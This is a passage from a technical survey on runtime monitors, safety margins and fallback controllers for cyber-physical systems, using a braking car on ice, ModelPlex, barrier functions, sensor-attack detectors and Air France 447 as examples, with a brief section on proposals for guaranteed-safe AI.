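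If the probe shows a dry road, the car can keep its speed until 36.4 m remain, whereas a filter with the wide set [3, 8] and no probe would start braking at 80 m on every road. This gain depends on the grip staying the same all the way to the obstacle. If the asphalt is dry at 82 m and ice begins at 40 m, the car crashes just as it did without the probe. If ice could begin anywhere, the car has to keep the full 80 m at all times, even with a monitor.

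### A general margin

The same reasoning applies to other systems if the engineer can limit how far the real state moves from the predicted one before the fallback takes over. Let the real system and the model start in the same state and receive the same actions, and let d(t) be the distance between their states after time t. Suppose that at any given state, the model's rate of change is wrong by at most ε. Suppose also that the model is Lipschitz with constant L, so two states a distance d apart have predicted rates of change that differ by at most L·d. The distance then grows for two reasons, the model's error and the gap that has already opened:

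rate of change of d ≤ ε + L·d.

Starting from d = 0, this gives after a delay τ

d(τ) ≤ (ε/L)·(e^(Lτ) − 1).

For short delays, the bound is close to ε·τ. The filter must keep the system in states where the state predicted for time τ, and every state within this distance of it, lie inside the recoverable set.

For a car that brakes fully on ice while its model uses θ = 7, ε is 4.5 m/s², of which 0.5 comes from the disturbance. L is 1 per second, because a speed error turns into a position error at that rate. After 0.1 seconds the bound is 0.47 and the exact worst case is 0.45 (both combine metres and metres per second). After two seconds the bound is 28.8 and the exact worst case is 12.7, so the exponential bound can be very pessimistic for long delays. While the car cruises, ε is only 0.5 and the deviation after one step is about 0.05. Nearly all of its margin is then the 2 m it travels before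 the alarm and the 80 m the fallback needs. If the brakes took another 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, the margin would grow by 4 m.

An engineer who wants to compute the margin has to know four things in advance:

- ε, as a limit that still holds after the mismatch begins. This amounts to a second model set, wider than the one the monitor tests. Data from dry roads cannot supply it. In the example it comes from knowing that ice lowers θ to 3 and no further.
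- L, over all the states the system might reach during the delay.
- The longest delay, including the time the fallback needs to take effect. A T-detectable mismatch gives a hard limit, while random noise gives only a delay that the monitor will probably not exceed.
- The recoverable set of the fallback, which depends on what the fallback itself assumes.

### ModelPlex

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive monitors from a safety proof. They write the controller and the physics as one program in *differential dynamic logic*, which can express statements about every run of a program or about at least one run. Their running example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and m. The level changes at rate f, which the controller sets at least every T seconds to a value between −1 and (m − x)/T, so the tank cannot overflow before the next update. A theorem prover shows once,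 before operation, that every run of this program is safe.

Checking the level itself would be no use as a monitor, because a violation means that the tank has already overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer instead check whether the model could have produced the latest transition. Their method starts from the formula "some run of one control cycle leads from the old state to the new one", which a computer cannot evaluate quickly. The theorem prover replaces the differential equation with its solution and removes the remaining "there exists" and "for all" conditions. Some of the resulting conditions hold in every state, and the prover discards them. The rest become the monitor. With old level x and new values x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺, where t⁺ is the time since the last run, the tank's monitor is

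−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T, x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

The prover verifies each simplification, so any transition that passes the check is proven to fit the model. If every transition so far has passed, the safety proof covers the current state.

This check, the *model monitor*, runs at the start of each control cycle. A *controller monitor* runs after the controller chooses an action but before the actuators receive it. It checks only the conditions on the controller and replaces a forbidden action with a fail-safe one from the verified model. It therefore works with any controller, including a learned one.

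The model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which checks whether the chosen action keeps the system inside the proof's invariant until the next cycle even if the physics deviates from the model by up to a bound δ. If the model monitor fails, the current state is guaranteed to be safe only if the prediction monitor passed one cycle earlier. Without a bound on the deviation, the tank could overflow between two measurements whatever the controller did. The other two monitors would still work, but the fail-safe action would reduce the risk without guaranteeing safety.

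In a simulation with a two-second control cycle, the controller monitor stopped an unsafe flow at four seconds. An unmodelled inflow of 0.05 began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it one cycle later, at 14 seconds. The disturbance was small enough for the fail-safe action to keep the tank from overflowing.

Exact models make the monitors too sensitive, so Mitsch and Platzer also show how to include sensor error, clock drift and disturbances in the models. Their controller monitors for a cruise control, a robot and a speed-limit system contain only 78 to 163 arithmetic and logical operations, and the prover derived each in under 25 seconds. Mitsch and Platzer report a prediction monitor only for the water tank.

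The prediction monitor looks only one cycle ahead, which is not enough when a mismatch lasts. Suppose the car's proof uses the dry invariant, "at least v²/11 metres remain", and the bound δ allows for ice. At 38 m and 20 m/s, the monitor rejects another cruising step and the car brakes fully. The braking step passes because at least 36.0 m remain afterwards and the invariant requires 35.5 m. After a second icy step, only about 34 m may remain, but the invariant requires 34.6 m and the car is already braking fully. To cover lasting ice, the proof must use an invariant that the fallback can preserve on ice, in this case "at least v²/5 metres remain".

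### Barrier functions and delay

A control barrier function can include such a margin. *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees* (Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas, 2022) considers attackers who take over some of a system's actuators. A detector that waits until the system reaches the edge of the safe set fails if there is any measurement error or delay. The paper's detector therefore starts checking in a band just inside the edge, where the barrier function h lies between 0 and c. It uses two successive measurements to estimate how fast h is falling and raises an alarm if that rate, after allowing for estimation error, exceeds a limit. The limit tightens the longer the system stays in the band.

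Garg and colleagues prove that the detector misses no attack that could force the system out of the safe set. It can raise false alarms, and it ignores harmless attacks by design. The proof requires a known bound on the unmodelled dynamics and requires that, everywhere in the band, the unaffected actuators can stop h from falling whatever the attacked ones do. The theorem does not give the band width c needed for a particular detection delay.

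Garg and colleagues simulated a 4.5 kg quadrotor hovering at 5 m, with attacks on one motor lasting up to 0.93 seconds. It crashed without the detector but stayed up with it, although some alarms came late and the recovery controller gave up control of the heading. With an earlier version of the method that always assumed an attack, the quadrotor crashed even when there was none. They note that the starting state didn't meet that version's requirements, so the comparison shows how restrictive it can be to always assume an attack, not that doing so always fails.

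There is a delay even when nothing is wrong, because a controller measures the state only every T seconds and holds its action in between. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) compares margins that account for this delay. The oldest uses the bound derived above, with ε replaced by the greatest speed at which the state can change. The others replace the exponential in that bound with tighter estimates. The table gives each method's margin on the rate of change of h for T = 0.1 seconds, and the smallest strip that each method can remove from the safe set of a simulated vehicle avoiding an obstacle of radius 10.

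| Basis of the margin | Margin, vehicle | Margin, spacecraft | Strip removed, vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential bound | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 14.2 | 1.2 × 10⁴² |
| Greatest speed times T | 570 | 2.9 | 0.54 |
| Largest change in the barrier condition over reachable states | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Second derivative of the barrier function | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.013 |

The first margin is mathematically correct but useless for the vehicle. Only controllers with the last kind of margin steered the vehicle through a corridor 0.3 units wide, while the best of the others stopped in front of it. Making the time step 10 times shorter makes the last strip 100 times narrower and the second and third strips 10 times narrower. All these margins assume that the dynamics are known exactly, so an engineer who thinks the model may be wrong has to add the margin for detection.

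### False alarms and speed

With random noise, a stricter false-alarm level lengthens the delay and therefore increases the margin needed. Suppose the car can see obstacles 82 m ahead and brakes gently as soon as one appears, while a betting monitor with Gaussian disturbances collects evidence of ice. On ice, the car needs v²/5 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the alarm. The table uses the average delays for the same guarantees as before and ignores the small loss of speed before the alarm.

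| Guarantee | Distance before the alarm at 20 m/s, u = 0.1 | Highest safe speed, u = 0.1 | Highest safe speed, u = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, if the test starts as the road freezes | 8 m | 19.3 m/s | 16.4 m/s |
| At least an hour on average before a false alarm | 30 m | 16.8 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| At most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first hour | 38 m | 16.0 m/s | 8.8 m/s |
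| At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, if the road freezes after an hour | 52 m | 14.8 m/s | 6.9 m/s |

A car relying on the dry set could drive at 30 m/s with the same view. At u = 0.1, each tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate adds about three steps to detection, or 6 m at 20 m/s. A firm probe nearly removes this dependence, because at u = 0.34 detection under the hourly guarantee takes only about two steps.

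The average delay is also too short to base a safety margin on. Under the hourly guarantee at u = 0.1, it is 15 steps, but the margin must cover about 39 steps for a 99% chance that the alarm comes in time. Allowing for 39 steps instead of 15 lowers the highest safe speed from 16.8 to 12.7 m/s.

An engineer can also tune the detector to reduce the margin needed. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) computes ellipsoids that enclose every state a hidden attack can reach under a given detector, then redesigns the detector to make those ellipsoids as small as possible.

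### Detection deadlines

A fixed detector setting wastes effort when the system is far from danger and may be too slow when it is close. In *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Akowuah and Kong argue for faster detection near unsafe states and fewer false alarms elsewhere. They estimate a *detection deadline*, the time by which an alarm must come, and adjust the amount that a running-sum test subtracts from each residual. *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS*, by Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong, varies the length of the detection window instead.

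*Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) computes the deadline from reachable sets while the system runs. The computation starts from the latest state estimate that has already left the detection window, because an attacker may have falsified the newer ones. It then encloses, step by step, all the states that permitted actions and bounded disturbances could lead to. The deadline is the last step before this enclosure touches the unsafe region. The detector averages its residuals over a window of that length, up to a preset maximum. When the window shrinks, the detector rechecks the data that would otherwise drop out unexamined.

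They simulated five systems under three kinds of sensor attack, with 100 runs for each of the 15 combinations. Across all 1,500 runs, the adaptive detector missed the deadline in 96, and a detector with a fixed window missed it in 1,132. However, the adaptive detector's false-alarm rate exceeded a set limit in 478 runs, compared with 224 for the fixed one. In the hardest case, delayed readings in a turning vehicle, the adaptive detector missed 76 of 100 deadlines and the fixed one missed all of them.

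In another test, a scaled-down car drove at 4 m/s with a false 2.5 m/s added to its speed reading. The adaptive detector raised an alarm at the first step, while a detector with a fixed 30-step window raised one only after the car had left its safe speed range.

This deadline marks when the system could first reach the unsafe region, which can be long after it has left the recoverable set. If a car is 100 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s and only a collision counts as unsafe, the deadline is 47 steps away, but on ice the car has to start braking within eight steps to stop in time. The engineer can correct this by also counting every state with too little room to stop as unsafe, but the room needed depends on the model. A dry-road model would give a deadline of 28 steps, which is 20 too many if the road is icy.

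## What a system can soundly do once its model is refuted

Even a timely alarm leaves the system without a safety proof, because the old proof depended on the model that the alarm refuted. Whatever the system does next needs a new guarantee, which must rest on assumptions that the alarm did not refute.

### The argument for a fallback

For the car, the fallback is full braking. The argument that it is safe has five premises:

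- An engineer has proved that the fallback keeps the system safe from every state in its recoverable set, for every model in a wider model set. Full braking from 20 m/s stops the car within 80 m for every θ in [3, 8].
- The real dynamics lie in the wider set and stay there for as long as the fallback runs.
- The system is still in the recoverable set when the alarm comes.
- The fallback takes effect before the system leaves that set.
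- The measurements that the fallback uses are accurate to within known bounds.

Engineers keep backup controllers simple so that they can finish proving them safe before operation. The proof has to cover a wider set of dynamics that includes the original model, because some alarms are false. For example, if a car's fallback is safe only on ice, a false alarm on a dry road could cause an accident.

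The proof needs only one consequence of the wider set to hold for the real dynamics, that each full-braking step lowers the speed by at least 0.25 m/s. It does not depend on whether a drop of 0.28 m/s at full braking comes from ice or from gravel. A dry road with θ = 7 and a gravel push of 0.42 m/s also meets the 0.25 m/s condition, although the push is far outside the disturbance bound.

The system can check whether its state is in the recoverable set only through its sensors, so it must keep the margin calculated earlier. Switching to the fallback earlier makes it more likely to be in time but causes more needless interventions. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular design that starts the last available manoeuvre just before it is too late. But the system computes that moment from its model, and for the car at 20 m/s the dry model puts it at 36 m from the obstacle instead of 80 m.

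A fallback can do harm if its own sensors fail. With a failed inertial navigation system, the F-16's ground-collision system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its requirements forbid an automatic recovery while a supporting subsystem has failed. *Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) allows for less drastic sensor errors by giving the safety filter an interval for each state variable instead of a single value. The real state stays safe if the intervals always contain it and the disturbance stays within a known set.

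### Where the assumptions have to stop

The wider set can be wrong too. Suppose the car brakes fully and its speed drops by only 0.15 m/s. Then θ lies between 1 and 2, which refutes [3, 8] as well. An engineer could prepare a third set, [1, 8], for which the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 400 m. If θ can fall to 0.5, a steady disturbance of +0.05 m/s per step cancels the brakes, and no stopping distance is long enough.

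If the engineer assumes nothing about the new dynamics, no action is provably safe. For any action, some rule fits every transition recorded so far and then sends the system into an unsafe state. The rule may change over time, so this is true even of an action that worked in the same state a second ago. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) accept a version of this limit for robots that learn by trial and error. They write that without prior knowledge of the dynamics, training cannot come with a hard guarantee of safety in every state, so they try to make falls as rare as possible.

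Every chain of fallbacks therefore ends in an assumption that no further fallback covers, but engineers can choose that assumption well. In the car's model, full braking gives the lowest next speed of any brake command for every positive θ, so the car should brake fully even after the data have refuted every set the engineer prepared. Full braking is the best available action on a straight road, but it does not guarantee that the car will stop in time.

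### Backup controllers, stops and wider sets

The *Simplex architecture* pairs a complex primary controller, which nobody has fully verified, with a simpler backup controller. When a monitor detects an imminent violation of the safety limits, a decision module switches to the backup. The first industry standard for such systems on unmanned aircraft, from ASTM, builds on this design.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches to the backup controller. One verifies the controller, the monitor and the switch. The other accepts any backup, even a neural network, and simulates each trajectory it proposes. If the simulation shows a safe path to a known safe region, the system stores that path. If a later proposal fails, the system follows the last path it stored. This works well against a bad backup controller, but once the model is refuted, the simulations and the stored path are invalid too.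 Hobbs and colleagues also note that predictions become more sensitive to noise and model errors as the backup trajectory gets longer, which favours computing a large safe region in advance and keeping the path to it short.

Stopping is the most familiar backup. Ground vehicles and aircraft that land vertically can come to rest in a safe place. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so engineers give them safe circles to fly, and spacecraft can move to safe orbits. Cutting the power may not stop a vehicle, because a car without power or brakes keeps rolling.

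A system can also keep its policy and filter running and return to the widest model set. The car can do this if it has at least 80 m of room at 20 m/s, or if it first slows down enough for the room it has. With 36 m, it would have to be driving at 13.5 m/s or less. It must also discard the measurements from before the change, because keeping them would empty its consistency set.

### Keeping a fallback plan ready

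*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds the recoverability requirement into the controller's planning. It considers robots that use a neural network to estimate part of their state from camera images. The network may fail on unfamiliar images, leaving the robot with only a few reliable measurements, such as its speed. A *recovery set* is a set of states in which a simple policy keeps the robot safe using only those measurements, whatever the disturbance. For a drone, one example is the set of states in which it is standing in a field with its motors off.

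At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan uses only the reliable measurements and must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every disturbance and every tolerated estimation error. Both plans must begin with the same action. If an alarm comes at the next step, the robot has already carried out the first action of its fallback plan and can continue with the rest. If there is no alarm, the controller plans again.

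Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot satisfies its constraints throughout if a solution exists at the start and the monitor raises the alarm no later than the first intolerable estimation error. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It kept a landing area on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a plan to reach the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera failed crash-landed on the road.

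The monitor needs examples of failure to set its alarm threshold. Sinha and colleagues record trial runs with the true state known, take the anomaly score at the first intolerable error in each run, and set the threshold near the low end of these scores. With n recorded failures, the probability of missing a failure is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + D,

where the engineer chooses δ, and D measures how much the conditions at failure differ between the trials and real operation. If D is zero, a total risk of 5% requires at least 19 recorded failures and a risk of 1% requires at least 99. With fewer, the monitor can meet the limit only by raising an alarm every time.

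The researchers tested the whole system on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The network had learned from 40,000 images of clear mornings, but the weather could turn bad during a run. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centre line, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, they tested it on 900 more. With a risk limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and it would have failed without the fallback in more than 80% of the runs where the fallback took over. The false-alarm rate was near zero for risk limits as low as 5%.

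In this work, perception fails while the dynamics and the disturbance bound stay as assumed, so the fallback plan from the previous step is still valid. If the dynamics change, that plan is valid only if the controller computed it for a wider model set. For example, the car could plan its normal driving with [6, 8] and its emergency braking with [3, 8]. It would then need about 80 m of room at 20 m/s both before and after the alarm, so the narrower set would improve its normal driving but would not let it approach obstacles more closely.

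### Learning new dynamics or discarding controllers

The car can also estimate the new grip. The drop of 0.28 m/s implies that θ is at least 2.3, which gives a worst-case stopping distance of 111 m from 20 m/s. This assumes that the disturbance bound still holds and that the grip stays at its new value, but the data have just shown that either the bound failed or the grip changed. If gravel caused the drop, the estimate is wrong. The car also has to brake hard to learn the grip, so it needs a safe action before it has a new model.

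*Unfalsified control*, which Safonov and Tsao introduced in the 1990s, tests controllers, rather than models, against the data. Suppose each candidate controller brakes in proportion to the car's excess speed, u = K·(v − r), where r is the target speed, and the engineer requires every step to close at least 10% of the gap between v and r. On ice, the car brakes at u = 0.5 from 20 m/s and slows by 0.15 m/s in one step. A controller with K = 0.25 would have given the same command if the target had been 18 m/s, and the drop closes only 7.5% of that 2 m/s gap. For K = 0.5 the target would have been 19 m/s, and the drop closes 15% of the gap. The data therefore refute K = 0.25 but not K = 0.5. A single record can test many controllers that never ran, without any estimate of θ.

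The method still assumes that some candidate on the list can meet the requirement under the new dynamics. A candidate stays on the list until the data refute it, so it may fail at a speed or in a bend that the record doesn't contain. When a car is approaching an obstacle, the first evidence against a controller may be a crash.

| Response | What it assumes after the alarm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
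| Verified backup controller | The dynamics lie in the set used for the backup's proof | The state is already outside the recoverable set |
| Stop | The system can come to rest, and resting there is safe | Aeroplanes cannot stop in the air, and a stopped car can be in the way |
| Power cut | The system reaches a safe state without control | A car rolls on |
| Return to the widest model set | The dynamics lie in that set | The system has too little room for the wider set |
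| Stored fallback plan | The model used for the plan still holds | The alarm refuted that model |
| Learning the new dynamics | The new dynamics stay fixed long enough to learn, and the disturbance bound holds | The system needs a safe action while it learns |
| Discarding refuted controllers | Some candidate controller works | The refutation comes too late |

### Theorems that assume a fallback

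Recent papers on reinforcement learning often assume that a good fallback exists. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, converts a safety budget for a whole drive into a limit on the risk of each action. The shield divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and tightens the limit in dense or fast-changing traffic. The theorem guarantees that every executed action stays within the limit, provided that every state the car meets offers at least one action that does. That assumption is most doubtful in dense traffic, where the limit is strictest and low-risk actions are probably scarcest.

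In four simulated driving tasks, this shield cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The theorem doesn't rule out the remaining collisions, because it bounds an estimated risk based on the distance to other vehicles.

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, combine a learned policy with a fallback that provably reaches a goal region and stays there. Their method switches between the two step by step and keeps the fallback's goal-reaching guarantee. It needs no dynamics model while it runs, but the fallback's proof still applies to particular dynamics. Malaniya and colleagues also state that the method does not detect or prevent constraint violations along the way.

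A poor fallback can be worse than none. Daneshmand and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk, with a separate recovery controller that took over whenever the robot left a region around its upright pose. On a four-legged robot called Ant, 8.7% of the recoveries ended in a fall. Two earlier methods that used this recovery controller, which the researchers had adapted to the same training procedure, fell more often than a robot trained without any recovery:

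| Method on Ant | Average falls during training |
|---|---|
| No recovery controller | 37,600 |
| Adapted Recovery RL | 51,987 |
| Adapted Safe Legged | 55,202 |
| SafeExplorer | 866 |

Daneshmand and colleagues blame a cycle in which the robot relies on the recovery controller, keeps returning to states where recovery fails, and never learns to avoid them. SafeExplorer breaks the cycle by imitating the recovery controller only when a recovery succeeds, but it could not make up for a sufficiently bad controller. On a two-legged walker, weak recovery controllers caused about three times as many falls as training without recovery and prevented the robot from learning its task. The researchers recommend measuring how often a recovery controller succeeds before relying on it.

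The comparison leaves out the falls that occurred while training the recovery controller. If those falls are counted against a single training run, SafeExplorer's advantage over training without recovery shrinks from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant. The figures also come from simulated training with unchanged physics, so they give little evidence of how a fallback would cope with new dynamics.

### Air France 447

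Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that a handover to a human is always safe. Air France flight 447 is a well-known counterexample. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The flight computers detected inconsistent speed readings, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a control mode without the usual protection against stalling. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the pilot at the controls then raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

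The alarm was correct and prompt, and the aircraft was still flyable. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, and the crew had a procedure for flying without them. The crew was the fallback, and it failed because nobody had trained them to fly by hand at high altitude or to use this procedure there. When the measured speed became very low, the computers also rejected the angle-of-attack readings that the stall warning used, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. It sounded again when the pilot lowered the nose and the readings became valid.

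The crew were a fallback without a safety proof. Pilots can handle situations that no engineer has listed, so handing control to them may still be the best choice when the data have refuted every prepared model. But a handover needs its own evidence, such as pilots' success rates in simulations of the same failure, and it needs to leave the crew enough time to understand what has happened.

### Guarantees for general AI systems

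*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending model-based guarantees to advanced AI. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification under the world model. In the same year, the British research agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop this approach.

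If observations contradict the world model, the proof loses its basis, as the car's does, and any backup system must satisfy the same premises. The critic Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world detailed enough for strong guarantees against complex threats. His objection applies even more strongly to the backup, which has to work after the best available model has failed. The proof for the car's backup needs only a lower limit on the speed drop per braking step. It's hard to name an equivalent quantity for an AI system that writes software or advises people, although restricting the system to a narrow task with a few physical outputs would make this easier.

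### False alarms and the return to normal control

A sound fallback keeps a false alarm from being dangerous, but the false alarm may still be disruptive. During the development of the F-16's ground-collision system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where a false alarm does little harm but failing to detect a person in the doorway could injure them.

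A graded response can reduce unnecessary stops. With a betting monitor, the car could slow to 13.5 m/s when the wealth reaches 5 and brake fully when it reaches 20. At 13.5 m/s with 36 m of room, the car is safe on ice, so the monitor can wait for stronger evidence before stopping it. However, the car has to start slowing while it still has enough room, and starting at 20 m/s with 36 m left would be too late.

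After an alarm, the system also needs a rule for returning to normal control. An *unlatched* filter hands control back as soon as the state is safe again, while a *latched* filter keeps the backup in control until a separate condition holds. The F-16's system, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground. An unlatched filter suits a system that came too close to a limit while its model was correct. Once the model is refuted, a latched filter is the better choice, because an unlatched one would use the refuted model to decide when the state is safe.

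*UniIntervene++* (2026) learns when to take over from a robot's policy, how to correct it and when to hand control back by comparing estimated values, and this comparison changes as the policy improves. Such estimates may help choose good moments to switch in familiar conditions, but they do not show that the original model holds again. In Sinha and colleagues' framework, the fallback stays in control once it has taken over, and they leave the return of control for future work.

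The car's release condition has to be about the road. A full-braking drop of 0.72 m/s after the icy patch shows that the road under the wheels is dry. But the grip has already changed during the drive, and the proof of the 36 m stopping distance holds only if the grip is constant. The car can return control to its usual policy, but its filter has to keep the wide set [3, 8] until other evidence, such as a road temperature well above freezing, rules out more ice ahead.
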